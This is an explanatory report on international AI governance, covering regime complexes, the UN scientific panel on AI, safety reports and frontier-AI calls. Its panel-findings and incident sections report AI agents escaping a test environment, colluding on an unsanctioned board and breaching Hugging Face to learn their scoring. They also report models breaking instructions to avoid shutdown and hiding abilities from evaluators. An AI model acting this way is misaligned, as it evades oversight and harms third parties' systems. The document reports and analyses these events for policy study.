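# Structures for international AI governance, from shared scientific assessment to a nuclear-style treaty

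## What is a regime complex, and which structures are proposed for AI?

International AI governance is the set of arrangements through which states jointly study, steer or restrict artificial intelligence. For years, governments and international bodies mostly issued principles, in the form of ethics codes, declarations and recommendations. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a study of a body that China proposed in 2025, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) describe a newer phase in which states build institutions, such as expert panels and treaties, each with its own members and rules.

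Some early proposals called for a single institution. In spring 2023, three co-founders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The new body would oversee work on AI far beyond human ability. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. Less than a year later, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the search for one institution had faded, and many analysts expected a set of overlapping institutions, which political scientists call a regime complex.

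### Regimes and regime complexes

A regime is what states share when they cooperate on one subject over a long period. The usual definition, from the political scientist Stephen Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), gives a regime four parts: principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures. Because states share these, each knows roughly what to expect of the others. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct. Norms are general rights and obligations, while rules are specific requirements or prohibitions. Procedures are the ways states make and carry out joint decisions.

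Krasner gives the protection of diplomats as an example of a regime. Governments expect one another to keep foreign envoys safe, even in bad times. Spies who pose as diplomats and agencies that bug embassies weaken this regime, but their secrecy suggests that nobody disputes the underlying norm. When groups with the Iranian government's approval seized American diplomats, Iran challenged the norm itself. More generally, Krasner distinguishes changing a regime's rules or procedures, which adjusts the regime, from abandoning its principles and norms, which replaces or ends it.

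A regime is therefore more than a treaty, which may be a one-off bargain, and it does not need an organisation. Scholars disagree about how much regimes matter. According to Krasner, Susan Strange, a critic of the whole concept, holds that regimes collapse easily once bargaining power or national interests shift. Others hold that regimes can change what states do, at least where all states would be worse off acting alone.

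Krasner's definition fits a subject with one set of rules, but many subjects have several. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) introduced the term "regime complex" for an array of partly overlapping institutions on one subject, none of which ranks above the others. Its case study was the ownership of seeds, plant extracts and plant genes. People treated these as common property for centuries, but during the twentieth century governments came to treat them as national resources, and companies won patents and similar rights over improved varieties. The new rules came from five separate sources, including a convention on plant breeders' rights, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property and the UN biodiversity convention.

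Raustiala and Victor expected this kind of arrangement to have three effects. States take each question to whichever forum suits them best. The rules of different institutions can contradict each other, and negotiators often choose broad wording that leaves the conflict to be settled later in practice. Existing rules also limit what negotiators can agree on next.

Climate change is the better-known example. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2010) describe a continuum from a single institution with comprehensive, hierarchical rules to a scatter of institutions with no core and hardly any links. Climate governance falls in between, with a nearly universal UN framework convention, smaller clubs such as the G20 group of large economies, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the science. It also includes the Montreal Protocol, a treaty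 to protect the ozone layer, which some studies found had reduced warming gases more than the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty meant for that purpose. Keohane and Victor expect a single comprehensive regime only where nearly all the most powerful states want similar things across the whole subject. Where their interests diverge, major states may prefer a regime complex to any single institution they could realistically get.

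Guey and colleagues call the regime complex the standard way of describing AI governance, and they cite an earlier inventory of more than a hundred institutions. Whether one central body would govern AI better is a separate debate.

Nearly all international organisations are intergovernmental. Their power rests with the member governments, as E-International Relations' *Introduction to International Governmental Organisations* explains. A supranational body can make decisions that bind its member states without each state's consent to each decision. According to Carleton University, the European Union is supranational in economic matters and intergovernmental in foreign and military policy. A government that joins an intergovernmental body can usually refuse each new obligation as it comes up, whereas one that joins a supranational body agrees in advance to accept decisions it may later dislike.

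### What states would be governing, and why they hesitate

Most proposals for joint rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model from two years ago may be unremarkable today.

Developers create these models through training, in which computers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers to improve its performance. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, so 10^25 FLOP is ten trillion trillion steps. A rule can be limited to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold.

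The strictest proposals are meant to prevent loss of control and superintelligence. Loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, one that acts without a person approving each step. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Humans could also lose control of a less capable system, but the consequences would be much worse with a superintelligent one.

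*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives three reasons why a state might want joint rules. First, a country that races to build superintelligence may lose the race. Second, the race may lead to war, because it speeds up the automation of weapons and makes states fear that the balance of power is about to turn against them. Third, the competitors may cut corners on safety until humanity loses control of what they have built, a danger that earlier arms races did not pose.

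Two simple models from game theory, both of which Krasner mentions, help explain why separate decisions could lead there. In the prisoners' dilemma, two states would each rather see both sides develop AI cautiously than see both race, but each gains by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get the result they like less. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the worst result for both is that neither swerves. A race that ended in loss of control would look more like chicken, since the winner would suffer along with the loser. Cooperation can help in either situation, but Krasner says that it cannot where each state cares only about the gap between itself and its rival. He notes that regimes are rare in security, which comes closer to that description than trade does.

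Governments also have reasons to fear signing. Broad limits on AI would mean giving up some of its benefits, which is why most proposals to limit development would make the limits temporary, according to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). A state that keeps its word may also fall behind one that cheats, and cheating could be hard to spot because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Many proposals therefore emphasize verification, which is how parties check that the others are keeping an agreement. A more general obstacle, according to the Carnegie Endowment's paper, is that major powers and leading companies are competing for the economic and political rewards of AI and could lose an advantage under joint rules.

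### Five questions to put to any structure

How much a state risks by signing depends on the design of the agreement. Five questions bring out the main differences.

An agreement's scope may be a single danger or everything from privacy to weapons. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, describes the trade-off for AI rules in general. Narrow aims are easier than broad ones to turn into tests and to enforce, but they can miss harms that do not trace back to a single system or company.

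*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes international institutions by their degree of obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation means that a commitment binds a state in law, so that others can judge its conduct by the standards of international law. Precision means that the rules state unambiguously what they require, allow or forbid. Delegation means that states have given third parties, such as a court or an agency, authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

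Each of these features is a matter of degree and can vary independently. Abbott and colleagues classify existing arrangements by simplifying each feature to high or low. Some of their examples are below.

| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties | High | High | Low |
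| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| World Bank | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Group of Seven (G7) | Low | Low | Low |

An arrangement can also move up the scale. The Vienna Convention bound its parties mostly to general aims. Two years later, states added the Montreal Protocol, which set detailed rules on ozone-depleting substances. They then developed a procedure for countries that failed to comply.

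A high score does not mean that the rules are demanding, because a precise, binding treaty could require very little and a non-binding declaration could set the same standards of conduct as a treaty. The scores also do not measure whether states comply. Abbott and colleagues keep these matters separate so that researchers can test whether more legalised agreements lead to better compliance. They do not assume that more law is better, since looser forms may suit states whose interests differ widely.

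Guey and colleagues sorted fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions partly by how they admit members. Some require shared values, as the Global Partnership on AI does with its commitment to human rights and democracy. Others select by capability or region, or are open to every state, like UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. In their sample, the bodies that screen members by values also lean towards rights and safety, while those open to all without such a test give more room to sovereignty and economic development. For agreements that restrict AI, membership also determines whether the states with the most advanced AI are included.

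### The structures, from least to most demanding

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews forty-nine proposals for AI institutions and groups them into seven models by function, such as building scientific consensus, enforcing restrictions or distributing benefits. The list below is instead ordered by how much each structure requires of states. Several of these structures could coexist.

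1. A shared assessment is a joint scientific account of AI's capabilities and risks that binds no state to act. The best-known model is the IPCC, and the United Nations now has a scientific panel for AI.

2. Political commitments are declarations and codes of conduct in which governments say what they intend to do, without a legal duty to do it. The G7 countries, for example, issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023.

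3. A thin treaty is a binding agreement limited to one narrow class of danger, here loss of control. Its parties would remain free to deal with jobs, privacy or copyright as they chose.

4. Under a non-proliferation treaty for AI, some states would keep an advanced AI capability and the others would forgo it in return for benefits, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty separates states with nuclear weapons from those without. One version, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) attributes to Belfield, is a "Secure Chips Agreement" covering the most advanced AI chips.

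5. Under a halt agreement every party, including the leading ones, would stop work towards superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose one led by the United States and China, with compute thresholds for training, bans on dangerous research and a system for tracking AI chips.

6. International ownership would place the most advanced AI in the hands of a common body, which would develop and run it on behalf of its member states. The precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for an international authority that would own or manage the most dangerous atomic activities.

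## What does shared scientific assessment do, and is it enough?

A shared assessment requires less of states than any other structure on that list, because participating governments accept no limits on their companies or laboratories. Two such assessments now exist, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has a leading role in both.

### The two assessments

The older one is the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 as a review of the science on risks from advanced AI, with support from 28 countries and the European Union. The British science ministry, DSIT, released an interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), for a second summit in Seoul. In it, Bengio names the IPCC as the review's inspiration. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and another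 in 2026.

Governments back this report, but researchers write it, with Bengio as chair. A panel of representatives from about thirty countries, the EU and the UN comments on the drafts. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) notes that the chair has full editorial control, although panel members may publish a dissent. Ireland's representative did so in 2024, finding the tone too negative. The paper also describes the limits of the first edition, which covered only the risks of general-purpose AI, drew only on published sources and involved mostly wealthy countries.

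The newer assessment comes from the United Nations. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, member states committed to creating an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025 in resolution A/RES/79/325, which also created a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. States adopted the resolution by consensus, but six months later they disagreed over the panel's membership. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 experts, and the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2 for a term that runs until February 2029, according to the United Nations. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, Newsday reported. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

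The members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Two are from the United States, despite its vote, and two are from China. They elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel must publish an annual report and may add shorter thematic briefs. Its work should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and the panel cannot set rules or enforce standards, as UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* explains.

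The resolution also keeps the panel out of military matters, so the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse of AI. This is a large gap. For example, Rendall and colleagues' argument that a race for superintelligence could lead to war falls mostly outside what the panel may study.

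### What the panel found and what happened in Geneva

The panel first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. Its members broadly agree with the text, though none has to endorse every point.

The panel found that AI had improved quickly. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The panel also cites a study of AI agents, which are systems that plan and use tools to pursue a goal. In that study, the length of certain software tasks that leading agents could complete doubled every four to seven months. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. By recent estimates, the United States has 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%.

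The panel reports that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Models can increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a model with a dangerous ability might hide it from evaluators. Outsiders depend heavily on developers, who largely design the safety tests for their own models. Some disclosures are compulsory, but government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share.

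The panel is much less certain about the economy. Employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs or wages. The panel could not say whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to economy-wide growth. It also counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to voluntary codes, and found little evidence about which work.

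The panel presented these findings on 6 July at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 60 ministers among over 3,000 participants. Governments' priorities differed from the panel's. The consultations before the meeting drew over 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building, or helping countries develop and use AI, first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States took part only at working level, and its speaker, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption and economic growth.

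The two diplomats who chaired the Dialogue published a summary listing four areas of emerging agreement, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The first is that AI holds promise for development but also carries risks. The second is that gaps in computing power, skills and institutions determine which countries benefit. The third is that human rights, and children in particular, need protection, and the fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of the four covers loss of control, even though safe and trustworthy AI was one of the meeting's themes.

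In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several participants considered the meeting a partial success because the panel had given the UN a diagnosis that went beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Some also saw it as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance, while others found the talks abstract. Participants also pointed out that the mandates don't match, since the panel has three years but the Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

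### The Hugging Face incident

Four days after the Geneva meeting closed, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not notice it for days, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). In August, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how OpenAI scored the test.

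The known damage was small. Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models, but said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, according to Scientific American. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. Outsiders still had a limited view of the causes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that METR agreed to answer a specific set of questions rather than fully investigate the root causes.

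On 21 September, about ten weeks after the attack, the UN panel published its first thematic brief, which covered the incident. World leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), describes three conditions that researchers had long expected to precede loss of control: an AI system has a goal that conflicts with what people want from it, it has the ability to pursue that goal, and its environment lets it do so. Bengio said all three had now come together in a real system outside the laboratory.

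The panel offers two explanations, which call for different remedies. One is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity while its models were becoming more capable. If so, better containment would help a lot. The other, which the panel considers more serious, is that current training methods can give agents aims that nobody intended, so that they break safety rules they understand, and hide what they are doing. In that case, stronger barriers might also fail once agents can understand and plan around them. The panel looked at how aviation, medicine and cybersecurity manage risk through incident reports, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards. One member, Qinghua Lu, recommended adapting these practices but warned that they may not be enough for more capable agents.

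The panel concluded that the end of this incident gives no assurance about more capable systems. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. The evidence probably doesn't support a stronger conclusion. This still leaves open how much risk is acceptable, and governments disagree about that.

Several responses came before the brief. By early September, 80,000 Hours had recorded questions from the US Congress, an industry pledge, disclosures from two other AI developers and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. Others came later. In October, The Next Web reported that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading developer, how they contain and test their models. In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission was planning formal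 investigations. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A week later, Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year.

The Commission and California were using powers they already had under European and state law. The attack itself gave them reason to act, so it is hard to tell whether the brief influenced them. At most, the brief gave governments an interpretation of the incident that did not come from OpenAI or a competitor.

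### How the panel differs from the climate panel

The UN panel aims to be for AI what the IPCC is for climate change, according to SpaceDaily's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). But the panel and the IPCC work quite differently, and the International AI Safety Report differs from both.

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per assessment | Five to seven years | One year, with briefs in between | About one year |
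| Scope | Climate science, impacts and responses | Benefits and risks of non-military AI | Risks of general-purpose AI |
| Role of governments | 195 states approve the summary line by line | The General Assembly appoints members but does not approve the text | About 30 states send representatives, who comment on drafts |
| Final say on the text | Scientists for the full report, governments for the summary | The panel's members | The chair |

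The IPCC is slow partly because governments take part at every stage. They help to choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. A government that has accepted each line cannot easily disown the result, and Pouget and colleagues credit this process with bringing the findings directly into national and international policy. The long cycle also gives reviewers time to find mistakes. But critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. Approval has also become harder as climate change has grown more politicised, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, whose author negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

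A six-year cycle would be too slow for AI. If the length of the tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow three to eight times in one year and more than a thousand times in six. Even an annual report will be partly out of date by the time governments discuss it, so the panel has good reason to issue briefs.

The panel works faster because governments do not negotiate its text. UN officials do not review its findings either. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that this independence was contentious. Developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts and a modest channel through which governments could give the panel administrative guidance. Countries of the Global North strongly opposed any route for government influence. The drawback of this independence is that no government has endorsed the panel's findings. The United States, where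 many of the leading developers are based, did not even accept the list of members.

Speed also reduces scrutiny. The panel produced its preliminary report within about three months of its first meeting, and thematic briefs receive less scientific review than annual reports. The panel cannot rely on peer-reviewed research as much as the IPCC does, because much of the important work on AI appears first in preprints or company publications. For example, its account of how well AI can find software flaws draws heavily on Anthropic's own reports about its Mythos model.

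In 2024, before the UN had settled the design of its panel, Pouget and colleagues recommended splitting the work in two. The UN would run a slow, broad process in which governments helped write the reports, as they do at the IPCC. A separate body of independent scientists would report every year on advanced AI alone. Pouget and colleagues feared that a purely scientist-led UN panel would dilute the material on risks and lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

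The UN chose something close to the design they warned about. Their worry about dilution looks only partly justified so far. The preliminary report covers topics from farming to children's toys, but the panel put loss of control in the executive summary and then made it the subject of the first brief. The American vote gives more support to their worry about legitimacy, although a government that objects to any UN role here might also have rejected a panel modeled on the IPCC.

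The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise. Working groups would report twice a year and release drafts quickly. An advisory council would review the annual report before publication and could add footnotes. The footnotes could record disagreement without delaying the report for years.

### How an assessment could change what states do

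A non-binding assessment can still affect decisions, most simply by providing a common set of facts. The panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Without a shared source, their officials depend on what developers or the two leading powers tell them. Pouget and colleagues consider shared scientific understanding necessary for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation risks, but not enough to guarantee cooperation.

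Lawmakers already seem to use these assessments. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants said that a California law requiring companies to report on AI risks draws partly on the International AI Safety Report. They also said that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese law. These remarks come from an anonymous discussion, so they are modest evidence. But if they are right, officials in two rival countries now share some vocabulary from the report.

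Shared scientific assessment could also change how states see the AI race. A government that comes to believe that losing control of AI would ruin the winner too will see the race as a game of chicken rather than a prisoners' dilemma, and will have less reason to race, even against a rival it distrusts. But each side would still prefer the other to slow down first, and scientific evidence cannot determine which side should.

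States could also agree on warning signs. The three conditions in the panel's brief could serve as a simple checklist for future incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology uses a more detailed list of indicators for loss of control. It applies the list to the Hugging Face attack and finds that the agents acquired resources without authorisation and pursued a goal that had drifted from the intended one. If governments agreed on such a list in advance, they would have less room to argue about whether an incident was serious. They would also need comparable information, but rules on reporting AI incidents currently vary between jurisdictions.

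Finally, an assessment can put pressure on governments and companies that do little. At the launch of the preliminary report, Guterres said "We can no longer say we did not know", as UN News (2026) reported. Opposition politicians, journalists and other states can now cite the panel when a government claims that the risks are speculative. The pressure is weak, though, because the panel does not rank countries or grade companies. In Geneva, its co-chairs also chose not to recommend policies, so there are no recommendations to measure anyone's performance against.

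### The climate record and late evidence

Climate change is the longest test of this approach, and the results are mixed. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and states adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change two years later. Scientific agreement probably helped bring about that treaty and the ones that followed. But global emissions kept rising for decades, even though governments had approved the IPCC's summaries. They accepted the science but still disagreed about who should cut emissions, by how much, and who should pay.

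An AI assessment could have more influence than the IPCC's in one respect, because it has to persuade far fewer decision-makers. Companies in two countries develop almost all the leading models. But those decision-makers have more to lose. Pouget and colleagues consider AI's effects harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more closely tied to national strategic interests. Much of the best data on frontier models is also proprietary, whereas climate scientists can measure temperatures without a company's permission.

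The timing may also be worse. The panel takes the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report. Governments need evidence before they make major decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. This is a problem for any structure that relies on assessment alone, because scientists establish findings after the fact and governments tend to wait until scientists agree. Some mistakes with AI may also be irreversible.

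The panel calls the dilemma serious but not insurmountable. It suggests harder and more realistic tests, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release, including incident reports. These would all produce evidence sooner, but they would not make anyone respond to it.

Ten days before the Hugging Face attack, the panel had written that AI agents were already violating instructions and that methods for controlling them were inadequate. No government could have acted on that report in ten days, but the warning was not new, and much of the research behind it was already public. OpenAI still ran its agents in an environment they could escape. More knowledge about the general danger would probably not have prevented the incident, but an obligation to contain the agents properly, with someone outside the company checking, might have.

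States could respond to the dilemma by deciding in advance what they will do if a particular warning sign appears, so that they don't have to start negotiating after the evidence comes in. But a binding promise of that kind is already a treaty commitment. An assessment can specify the warning sign and provide the experts who judge whether it has appeared, but it cannot oblige states to act.

### Criticisms of the UN panel

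Many of the panel's critics doubt that it is as independent as its name suggests. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that the panel has not made clear how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. They consider this more fundamental than any particular finding. One concern, raised by the Council on Foreign Relations, is that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The resolution that created the panel was also vague about its working methods. At the IPCC, by contrast, a plenary of all member states sets the rules on matters such as conflicts of interest.

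Each panel member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and UN rules govern their conduct. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on matters of substance. The panel also names its donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. These safeguards deal better with outside instructions than with the less direct influence of an employer or a shared professional outlook. But excluding everyone who works in industry would deprive the panel of expertise, since companies employ many of the people who know frontier models best.

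Other critics object to how the panel frames AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, approves of one line in the preliminary report, which attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, but argues that the panel otherwise obscures who is responsible. This matters for policy because a government that thinks of AI as something that simply happens will try to adapt to it and may overlook the companies that could change it. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, accuses the UN of reinforcing the concentration of AI that its own panel criticises.

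The panel has no power over any company or state, so the American objection that it exceeds the UN's mandate is hard to justify. A government might still worry that an authoritative UN account of the risks will later become the basis for binding rules, and some of the panel's supporters hope it will.

Others make the opposite complaint, that a panel with no power to recommend anything is too timid for the dangers it describes. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs reply that recommendations would politicise the panel's role as a source of evidence. The co-chairs are probably right, at least for now. A panel that called for limits on AI development would give the United States another reason to dismiss it, and governments that put development first might follow. Ressa has left the next step to governments. In an interview before the Geneva meeting, published in Global Issues' *Global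 push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), she said that no country could deal with AI alone and asked whether the UN's member states would act.

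## What else exists, and would one central body do better?

Besides the two scientific assessments, governments have signed a human rights treaty on AI and linked their national testing institutes. In the autumn of 2026, groups of leaders issued several joint calls for control of frontier models. Only the treaty creates legal duties, and it covers human rights rather than loss of control.

### The other pieces now in place

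The treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan signed later. China took no part in the negotiations. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members.

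Parties to the convention must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each government chooses whether to apply the same rules to private companies or deal with them in another way. The convention does not cover defence, and governments may exempt work that protects national security. Systems still in development are also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. It is unclear whether a test like the one OpenAI ran in July would fall under that exception. A conference of the parties discusses how well the convention works, but it has no inspectors and cannot order a company to do anything.

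The national institutes are government teams that test advanced AI models. Their network grew out of a statement of intent on AI safety science, annexed to the *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (Digital Watch, 2024). When it launched that November, its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It has since changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members compare methods and have tested models together. The network cannot make a developer hand over a model, so each institute depends on its own country's laws or on agreements with companies.

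The joint calls began on 21 September 2026, the day the UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face attack. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed the text. They asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body.

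The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries among the signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Hugging Face. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among these first signatories, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Two weeks later President Emmanuel Macron of France put the total at 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders.

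The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, test results in a standard format and alerts about serious incidents. Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down a model, including during training and internal use, which would cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped.

But the Paris Call would score low on Abbott and colleagues' scales of obligation, precision and delegation. Developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to meet safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which means little in a country that has none. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a joint mechanism for reporting incidents would help. Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the Call lacks teeth. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the Call's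 principles before they can sell in a market, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

On 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*). The summit's non-binding Bridgetown Call to Action urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power.

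Guterres used the summit to ask states for a framework on AI risks within a year. He wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot put these into practice alone, according to allAfrica. The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The result could be a treaty or another set of voluntary standards. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

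### A forecast from 2024

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expected something like this in their 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper on a regime complex for AI. They thought AI governance had to build scientific understanding, set standards for developing and using AI, share its benefits, and protect collective security, which includes preparing for any threat to human survival. They predicted that several institutions with different members would serve each of these four functions.

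They saw three advantages in this. Governments can work on several problems at once, without waiting for a single institution to take them all on. They can choose the members to suit the problem, with every state in one forum and a small group of capable or like-minded states in another. And they can start with non-binding agreements and build on them, making progress without treaties, which take years to negotiate and ratify.

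Klein and Patrick also identified two main drawbacks. With nobody in charge, institutions may duplicate work and leave gaps, and it may be hard to hold any government to account. Rivalry may also get worse, because a state that dislikes one institution can turn to another or create its own. They cited cyberspace as a warning, since disagreement among the major powers has left its governance extremely fragmented. To limit these problems, they recommended that countries agree on shared principles early and that rivals join at least some of the same forums. They approved of Britain's decision to invite China to the 2023 Bletchley Park summit.

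The forecast has held up well. No central body exists, most of the new arrangements are voluntary, and their memberships differ. Even Guterres, an early supporter of an IAEA for AI, said in Bridgetown that there was no single model for how countries should deal with AI risks, according to 谭. But the prediction was fairly safe, because most global problems have more than one institution working on them. We can also infer little from it about whether the arrangements will be good enough.

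Both drawbacks, overlap and rivalry, have appeared too. In nine weeks, three overlapping groups issued separate appeals about frontier AI. The Paris Call at least refers to earlier efforts, including September's call, and gives the institute network a role in making test methods comparable. Rivalry is harder to fix. China has proposed its own AI organisation, and the United States voted against the membership of the UN panel. Choosing members to suit the problem has let willing governments move quickly, but the Paris Call began without the United States or China.

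### The case for and against one central body

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) look for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and other regimes. They consider governance of a subject centralised to the degree that a single umbrella body has authority over it. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental cooperation relies on hundreds of agreements.

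One argument for centralisation is that a central body can have more political power. WTO rules are so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Where no body has that kind of authority, institutions can work against each other for years. The Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer, even though hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases. States took nearly three decades to agree on a correction.

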